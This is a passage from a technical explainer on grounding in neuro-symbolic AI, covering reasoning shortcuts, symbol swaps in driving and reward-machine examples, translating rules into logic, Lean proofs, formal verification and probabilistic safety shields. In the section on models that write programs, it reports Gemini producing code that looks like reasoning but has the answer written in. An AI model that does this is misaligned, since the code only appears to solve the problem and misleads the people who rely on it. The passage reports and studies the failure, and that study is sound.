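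Among the problems that Scallop solved and prompted Gemini did not, Scallop had the correct symbols in none of the cases for family relations, 14% for geometric objects and 16% for leaves. These figures don't measure how often Scallop hallucinates overall, because they leave out every problem that both systems solved. The leaf result also depends on the judgment of ten people who answered 45 questions each. About 60% of their answers rejected Scallop's reading of the edge or shape, and they hardly agreed on texture.

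Some of these cases are reasoning shortcuts, but the term also covers failures caused by a faulty program. In one example, Benjamin is the uncle of Timothy, whose son William has a daughter called Connie, and the question is how Benjamin is related to Connie. Gemini extracted the right facts, but the program had no rule for deriving an answer from them, so only a misreading of the text could produce the expected answer, "uncle". Scallop's network produced it by wrongly identifying Benjamin as Timothy's son, which would make him William's brother and so Connie's uncle.

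Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe symbol hallucination as a failure of prompted language models, but the experiments found it in the networks trained through a program. Training on answers rewards any misreading that produces the right answer. A prompted model has not been fitted to the program in this way, so its misreadings are more likely to produce wrong answers, which an auditor can notice and trace. In one example, the system answered "rubber" instead of "metal", and the extracted symbols showed that Gemini had misjudged the material of a green cylinder. A designer who tries many prompts and keeps the one with the most correct answers restores some of the reward for misreadings that produce right answers.

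### Does pretraining solve grounding?

There are good reasons to expect pretraining to help. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that it probably includes concept labels and training on many tasks, which are two of the remedies for shortcuts. A model that matches millions of images with their captions has to distinguish basic concepts such as colours and shapes. Captions that mention a red light without a pedestrian, or the reverse, would also stop the model from swapping those two concepts, which the driving rule allows.

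However, models trained on captions learn the ordinary meaning of a word, and a rule may need a narrower one. For example, whether "obstacle on the left" applies in a driving rule depends on how near the obstacle is and whether it is in the car's path. Marra, Genevès and colleagues warn that concept models built from pretrained models may inherit the pretrained models' semantic mismatches as well as their knowledge.

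*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing concept labels from three pretrained models with labels from people. Each cell gives precision (the share of the model's positive labels that were right), then recall (the share of true cases it found).

| Model | Synthetic 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
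|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The same model could be excellent on images of birds and nearly useless on synthetic images of coloured shapes. The models must have seen plenty of colours and shapes in training, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images were too unlike the training data.

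They then compared concept bottleneck models built with labels from people and from pretrained models. For the faces, the task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with human labels scored 0.95 for answers and 0.75 for concepts. The four that used pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.99 for answers but only 0.32 to 0.51 for concepts. On the synthetic shapes, one version scored 0.96 for answers and 0.31 for concepts, and much of the information about the answer had leaked into concepts that should not have contained it. The answer scores alone would have given no reason to pay for human labels.

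*Bongard in Wonderland* (2024) used a different test, Bongard problems, in which the solver must find the rule that separates two small sets of pictures. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues cite it together with Debole and colleagues' work as evidence that foundation models can miss basic visual concepts.

All three labelling models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to do better, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a model from late 2026 would label the same images. The gap between answer scores and concept scores is more likely to persist, because it comes from the layer on top, which can use inaccurate or leaky concepts whatever produced them. A designer who takes labels from a current model still needs to check them against a human-labelled sample of the actual images.

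### Models that write the program

A fixed program limits a system to one kind of question. A language model can write a new program for each problem, but the program may not do any reasoning. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to solve problems by writing Python. On tasks suited to programming, more than half of its programs had an answer written into the code. One problem was to count the large objects in front of one thing and behind another. Gemini wrote a program that set two counts to zero, worked through the image in the comments, then set the counts to 2 and 1. The program printed 3, but the correct answer was 1.

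Such a program looks like symbolic reasoning but is no more reliable than the model's guess. PIPS addresses this by separating the steps. The model first lists the relevant objects and their properties as structured data, then writes a program that takes this list as input. An evaluator rejects programs with hard-coded answers, syntax errors or the wrong type of output, and the model tries again. PIPS also asks the model beforehand whether a program would help. PIPS removed 65% of the undesirable programs and raised the average score over 30 tasks by 8.6 percentage points with Gemini, but by only 0.8 with GPT-4.1-mini. The evaluator can also send the list of objects back for correction, but it has no labelled concepts to compare the list with.

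Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, leave the rule to a search. Their system receives a few images that show an unknown concept and a few that don't, typically six of each. A vision-language model first proposes words for relevant objects, properties and actions. It then describes every image in these words. Finally, the search combines the words with "and", "or", "not" and counting to find the program that classifies the most examples correctly. For one puzzle it found

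```
exists_property(get_objects(IMG), round)
```

which is true of any image that contains a round object.

When several programs fit equally well, the search gives priority to words typical of the positive images. Each word's weight is proportional to the share of positive images that contain it, multiplied by the share of its occurrences in positive images. A word that occurs in five of six positive images and one negative image gets 5/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.69, while a word that occurs in all 12 images gets 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

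The program search raised average accuracy by 5.5 to 13.5 points for five open models compared with asking the same model for the rule directly, although it lowered the score on some individual datasets. It also helped GPT-5 on a set of tasks with complex logical rules about photographs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 78.5%. The program search scored 81.8% using GPT-5 without extended reasoning and about a seventh of the tokens, and 84.3% using GPT-5 with brief reasoning. These comparisons rest on a single run each, so differences of three points are weak evidence.

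The readable programs made some grounding problems easy to find. Models often left out the size of objects, although they could judge it when prompted. After the researchers added a function that queries size directly, an InternVL3 model reached 96% on the tasks with geometric objects. Another model's programs relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to distinguish the example images but had nothing to do with the correct rule. Deleting these words from the vocabulary raised accuracy by 13.3%. As in the brake-light example, the concepts were correct but the learned rule was wrong, and fixing it required someone who knew that colour was irrelevant.

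### One sentence, two formulas

If people already know the rules, a language model only has to translate them into logic. Suppose the rule is "The car may move forward only when the light is green and the road is clear." A faithful formula is

forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear)

An unfaithful one turns the arrow around:

(green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward

Both formulas are valid logic and use the same three concepts, so a solver would accept either. They allow different behaviour:

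| Situation | Car | Faithful formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light and clear road | Drives | Allowed | Allowed |
| Green light and clear road | Waits | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No green light, or road not clear | Drives | Forbidden | Allowed |
| No green light, or road not clear | Waits | Allowed | Allowed |

The reversed formula allows the car to drive through a red light but not to wait at a green one, even if the concepts are perfect.

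Ordinary language makes this slip easy. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the reversed formula as an example and explains it as meaning that the car "can move forward" when the light is green and the road is clear. Taken literally, a permission to move forward rules nothing out, so it doesn't constrain these three concepts. Someone has to decide whether the sentence means that the car must go under these conditions or that it may go only under them.

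Descriptions also leave out what readers already know. An explanation of Sudoku may not mention that a cell contains only one digit, but a formula without that condition lets a cell contain both 3 and 7.

### How accurate the translations are

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues measured how well language models translate ordinary language into logical formulas. Their benchmark has 18 tasks, including Sudoku and several driving datasets, each with a description and a correct formula. To score a translation, they count the combinations of true and false that each formula allows. In the car example, the faithful formula allows five of the eight combinations and the reversed one allows seven, with four in common. The reversed formula's precision is therefore 4/7, or 57%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. This gives it a fairly good F1 score of 0.67, even though it lets the car run red lights.

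They tested 11 open-weight models. The best, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.79, and 8% of its formulas had syntax errors. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters came second at 0.71, while its predecessor Gemma 3, nearly as large, scored only 0.04. Scores also varied widely with the type of problem. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.96 on a set of logic puzzles and 0.32 on a set of combinatorial problems. More detailed descriptions raised the average score across all models from 0.33 to 0.46. Asking for Python code for a constraint library gave a score of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for asking for the format that solvers read.

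With the best settings, gpt-oss-120b produced a formula equivalent to the correct one on 16 of the 18 tasks. Two smaller models produced no usable formula on about a third of the tasks. The researchers built the usable formulas into semantic probabilistic layers, which rule out any output that violates the formula. On average, the resulting systems scored within 0.03 of those with the correct formulas.

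A formula that is too strict makes some correct outputs impossible. On a task with geometric figures, one model's formula kept only 2% of the valid combinations, and the system's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Formulas that were too permissive did little harm in these tests. For the Warcraft maps, gpt-oss-120b's formula allowed 1.75 times as many outputs as it should have, but the score fell by only 0.03. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues suggest that the network learns from the training examples to avoid the extra outputs.

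That compensation is unreliable outside the training data. The layer guarantees only that outputs satisfy the formula it was given, so an unfamiliar image could still produce an output that the correct rule forbids. If the concepts are unlabelled, a looser formula may also allow more interpretations of them to fit the answers.

The benchmark covers only part of the translation problem, because each model received a complete list of the variables and their meanings. A model that starts from a traffic code would also have to decide which concepts the rules need. But the comparison left out the strongest commercial models of 2026, which may translate better.

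### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, a program can check a language model's reasoning completely. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a small program can verify them step by step. A model proposes a proof or its next step, and Lean accepts it or returns an error, after which the model can try something else. Marra, Genevès and colleagues name AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, and agents that combine language models with Lean as prominent examples of this approach. They add that developers also use such tools in training, since a checker can supply the supervision.

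This arrangement is unusually favourable for a neuro-symbolic system. The neural part can be wrong most of the time without affecting the result, because a bad suggestion only wastes effort. There is also no image to interpret, and the symbols get their meaning from definitions inside the formal system. The remaining grounding problem is whether the formal statement expresses the question that someone wanted answered.

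It may not, even if it looks right. Lean can prove the following for every natural number n:

n − (n + 1) = 0

Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so the statement is true in Lean but doesn't mean what it seems to. Most readers would expect −1. Contradictory assumptions can also make a theorem misleading. Lean will accept a proof of a theorem about "every natural number smaller than 0" whatever the theorem concludes, because there are no such numbers.

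The checker determines whether a formal statement is proved, but not whether the statement matches the original question. Marra, Genevès and colleagues make the same point about neuro-symbolic systems in general, whose guarantees cover the user's actual requirement only if the specification captures it. People therefore have to check the translation separately, ideally by trying cases with known answers. In the Lean example, setting n to 3 reveals the problem. For the driving rule, a traffic expert who has never seen a logical formula could go through the eight combinations and mark those that should be forbidden.

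## Relying on the concepts: explanations, verification and safety filters

Unlike Lean's symbols, which have definitions, a driving system's symbols come from a neural network. People rely on these learned symbols when they read the system's explanations, reuse its concepts under new rules, prove that it meets a safety requirement, or build a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Each use offers some guarantee about the symbols, but whether that guarantee extends to actual pedestrians and red lights depends on whether the symbols are correctly grounded.

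### Faithful explanations with the wrong cause

Suppose a system has swapped `red_light` and `pedestrian`, and someone steps onto the road while the light is green. The car stops, and the trace gives `red_light` as the reason. Marra, Genevès and colleagues would call this explanation faithful to the symbolic computation, because the rule did use `red_light` and the car would have driven on if that symbol had been false. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that the explanation is still misleading about the scene.

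The explanation can also lead to a dangerous correction. A safety driver who sees the green light might set `red_light` to false. Both hazard concepts are then false, so the car drives towards the pedestrian. To make a safe correction, the driver also has to check the concepts that the trace leaves out.

The trace also does not show why the extractor gave `red_light` a high value. The cause could be a lit lamp, the outline of a person or the brake lights of the car ahead. Marra, Genevès and colleagues suggest two complementary methods from interpretability research. One is to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Arthur Conmy and colleagues worked on automating this search in 2023. The other is to train a replacement model, which imitates the network with parts that are easier to interpret. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in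 language models this way in 2025.

In the swapped system, an investigator could find the internal features that raise `red_light` and suppress them one at a time. If suppressing a feature that responds to people lowers the value of `red_light`, and suppressing one that responds to traffic lights doesn't, the concept has the wrong name. But someone has to identify what each feature responds to, usually from example images, so the features have the same grounding problem as the concept. Checking `red_light` against a labelled sample is a quicker way to find out whether it responds to pedestrians. Circuit analysis is more useful for finding causes that nobody thought to label, such as the brake lights.

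### An ambulance with the car's concepts

Suppose engineers reuse the car's concept extractor in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross red lights but must still stop for people, so it proceeds exactly when `pedestrian` is false. The table shows what the ambulance does with three extractors that all gave perfect answers in the ordinary car.

| True scene | Correct concepts | Red lights and pedestrians swapped | Every hazard read as a red light |
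|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Red light only | Proceeds | Stops | Proceeds |
| Pedestrian only | Stops | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Both | Stops | Stops | Proceeds |

If the concepts are swapped, the ambulance waits at empty junctions and drives at people crossing the road. If they are merged, it never stops. All these decisions follow correctly from the new rule.

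Adding a concept can cause similar trouble. In continual learning, a system learns tasks one after another. Suppose the car's next task introduces stop signs and a rule that the car must stop at them. The network can satisfy this rule by treating stop signs as red lights, since both lead to "stop". Marconato, Morettin and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic systems struggle with continual learning because of such shortcuts. A concept that was already wrong can pick up another wrong meaning with each new task.

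### Swapped symbols in reward machines

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Some rewards depend on what the agent did earlier, for example whether it picked up a key before it reached a door. A reward machine tracks these earlier events with an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The designer normally also has to supply a function that recognises the relevant objects.

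Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, trained a network to recognise objects using only the rewards as the training signal. The agent moves around a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. At each step, the network returns probabilities for these four items and for an empty cell, and the automaton uses these probabilities to update the probability of each of its states. Training compares the automaton's predicted rewards with the actual ones.

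In one task, the agent has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. The rewards depend only on how many of the three it has visited, so the network can permute their names in 3! = 6 ways. It can also label the gem and the empty cell each as either "gem" or "empty", because neither affects progress. Therefore, 6 × 4 = 24 ways of naming the objects fit every possible sequence of moves. In another task, the agent must reach the pickaxe and the gem before the door and avoid the lava. Here the network can swap "pickaxe" and "gem".

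Five symbols allow 3,125 possible maps. On average, 27.3 of these maps fitted the tasks that only required visits, and 6 fitted the tasks that also ruled out certain items. Umili and colleagues consider these numbers low, but Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, a group that includes Umili, describe the number of shortcuts as extremely high.

The shortcuts did little harm within a task. The agents earned almost as much reward as agents with the correct recognition function, and generally much more than recurrent networks without the symbolic knowledge. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues explain that these shortcuts only rename the relevant objects, without merging them. The names matter once another task reuses them. If a new task required collecting the gem and avoiding the pickaxe, an agent that had swapped the two would collect the pickaxe and avoid the gem.

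### What a proof about "pedestrian" covers

Testing checks a finite number of inputs, while formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range. The property has to be written in mathematics, and nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore let a second network, the specification network, stand in for the definition. If f is the network that drives the car and g is one that detects stop signs, the property is

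if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", for every image x

To prove this, the verifier introduces a variable for every neuron in both networks and an equation for how the neuron computes its output. It then adds the negation of the property, which is that g detects a sign and f does not decelerate. A solver looks for values that satisfy all of these conditions. If there are none, the property holds for every image. Otherwise, the solution contains an image that violates it.

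Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 such tasks on small networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. In one test, the main network had to agree with a specification network that recognised a single class. All the traffic-sign networks passed, possibly because the images were only 16 by 16 pixels, but none of the digit networks did. A specification network can also restrict the search to realistic images. Without this restriction, the violations the solver found for the digit networks often looked like random noise.

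The proof covers only images in which g detects a stop sign. If g misses a sign half covered by snow, the property holds whatever the car does. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could provide specification networks.

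If the system's own concept extractor is used as g, the proof can be worthless. For example, all three versions in the table satisfy the requirement that the ambulance must never proceed when `pedestrian` is true, including the one that never stops, because its `pedestrian` is never true. With a separate, well-trained pedestrian detector as g, the solver could find an image in which g detects a person and the ambulance drives on. Verification can therefore expose a shortcut only if the concept in the specification is grounded more reliably than the concept in the system.

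Daggitt and Kokke (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe a more technical gap between a network and the program around it, which they call the embedding gap. A program may store a speed in kilometres per hour while the network expects a number between 0 and 1, so a proof about the network's numbers has to be translated into the program's units. The Vehicle language lets users write a specification once and compile it for training tools and theorem provers. This works when the conversion is a known function, as it is for speed, but no such function converts between pedestrians and pixels.

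### Verifying the network and the rules together

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, prove how much a small change to an image can affect a system that combines networks with probabilistic rules. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if it detects either hazard. The probability that the system obeys it is

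P(brake) + P(accelerate) · (1 − P(red light)) · (1 − P(car in front))

With their example values of 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, this is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

Suppose that small changes to the image can move P(brake) between 0.6 and 0.8, P(accelerate) between 0.2 and 0.4, P(red light) between 0.5 and 0.7, and P(car in front) between 0.7 and 0.9. Taking the worst value of each gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606, which is above 0.5, so the image counts as robust. The true minimum is slightly higher, at 0.612, because the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1. Taking the worst values separately can therefore make a proof fail, but it can't make an unsafe result look safe.

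The method took about 0.09 seconds per image on frames from real dashcam videos, while an exact verifier took 314 seconds per image for a digit classifier alone.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The proofs therefore cover only changes too small for a person to see. The method may fail to find a proof even when the system is robust, so the low figures don't show that such changes break it. Manginas and colleagues expect training designed for verification to extend the proofs to substantially larger changes.

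An image can also count as robust when the car behaves incorrectly. For example, if one network misses a red light and the other makes the car accelerate, the rule still holds. Such cases should have been rare in this experiment, because the detector was trained on labelled concepts and was 97.2% accurate, but they might not be rare with a detector trained only on driving decisions.

### Including perception errors in the proof

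Engineers can measure perception errors and include them in a safety proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this for quantities such as a vehicle's position. In the simplest version, engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs with known true positions. The errors in a new run under the same conditions have at least a 95% chance of staying within the 95th smallest of these 99 values. The verifier then computes every state the vehicle could reach with errors up to this bound and checks that none is unsafe.

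A single bound can be too loose, because a camera may be accurate at low speed but blurred at high speed. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the vehicle's states into regions and give each its own bound. They tested the method on a standard control problem with camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. The guarantee requires the true values and new runs that resemble the recorded ones. For `pedestrian`, the true values would have to come from labelled images, which would also reveal a swap.

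Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want perception components to accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with the evidence for it, a measure of uncertainty and the conditions under which the classification is reliable. When those conditions fail, the component should report "unknown" so that a simpler, verified controller can take over. This helps with fog or a dirty lens, but a network that has learned the wrong concept and applies it with high confidence may never report "unknown".

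### Shields

A shield checks each action an agent proposes against a safety specification and blocks any that would violate it. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield can work during training as well as in use, so a car can learn to avoid collisions without having any. A traditional shield can guarantee safety over many steps if it has a precise specification and a model of the environment.

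Traditional shields treat every action as either safe or unsafe, and their designers often assume perfect sensors. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a probability. The agent's policy π gives each action a a probability in the current situation s, and the shield changes it to

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

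where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the actions under the original policy. In their example, a network gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle in front, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

Suppose the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability, accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, and braking is always safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.14/0.64 = 0.22 and raises the probability of braking to 0.78. The chance of a crash falls from 36% to about 16%. Some risk remains because this kind of shield makes risky actions rarer without forbidding them. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024), which extends these shields to several agents, considers this an advantage because agents can also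 learn from unsafe actions.

Now suppose the network misses the obstacle, giving it a probability of only 0.05. The shield then rates accelerating as 95.5% safe and lowers the probability of accelerating only from 0.5 to 0.49. Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is never less safe than the original. The theorem still holds here, but it applies to safety as estimated by the shield.

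Their shield also solves a training problem. With a traditional shield, the agent updates its policy as if no actions had been blocked, so it may not learn the best safe behaviour. The probabilistic shield is differentiable, so the agent can train through it. Training also adds a penalty of −ln P(safe | s) for the shielded policy, which is the semantic loss applied to the safety rule. Yang, Marra and colleagues prove that training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every situation.

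Looking one step ahead isn't always enough, because accelerating towards a green light may be safe now but leave too little room to brake when the light changes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) therefore shield whole sequences of actions, such as driving to the next junction. The safety of a sequence is the product of the safety of its steps, averaged over the ways it could unfold. For example, a sequence of ten steps that are each 95% safe is only about 60% safe. A second network learns to estimate this average from experience, so the designer doesn't need a model of the environment.

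Ascari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated city map with a military zone to avoid and pedestrians who appear during school hours. When the safety estimates and the policy were learned together, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent that chose between the same sequences, and 83% fewer than one trained with a standard method for safety constraints. When the safety estimates were learned beforehand, the agent committed almost no violations. The results show the benefit of looking further ahead, but they assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they don't show how the shield would perform with a learned pedestrian detector.

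### When valid outputs are enough

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues do not think that shortcuts make neuro-symbolic systems unusable, since some users need only accurate answers that obey the rules.

This argument is strongest when the rules concern only the output. In the protein designs that Marra, Genevès and colleagues describe, the constraints cover properties such as the number of each amino acid and the total charge, which a program can check on the finished sequence without a neural network. A driving rule is different because half of it refers to the scene. Even if a car is guaranteed never to proceed when `pedestrian` is true, we know little about whether it will proceed when people are on the road until someone has tested whether `pedestrian` detects them.

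For a fixed task whose answers are easy to check, labelling the concepts may not be worth the effort. Marra, Genevès and colleagues similarly regard explanations as optional where people already have enough reason to trust a model. But cars stay on the road for years, and software updates and unfamiliar places can change both the rules and the scenes. Their designers should at least label and test the concepts that the safety rules mention. For the ambulance, they should start with `pedestrian` and can leave mistakes about `green_light` until a rule uses it.
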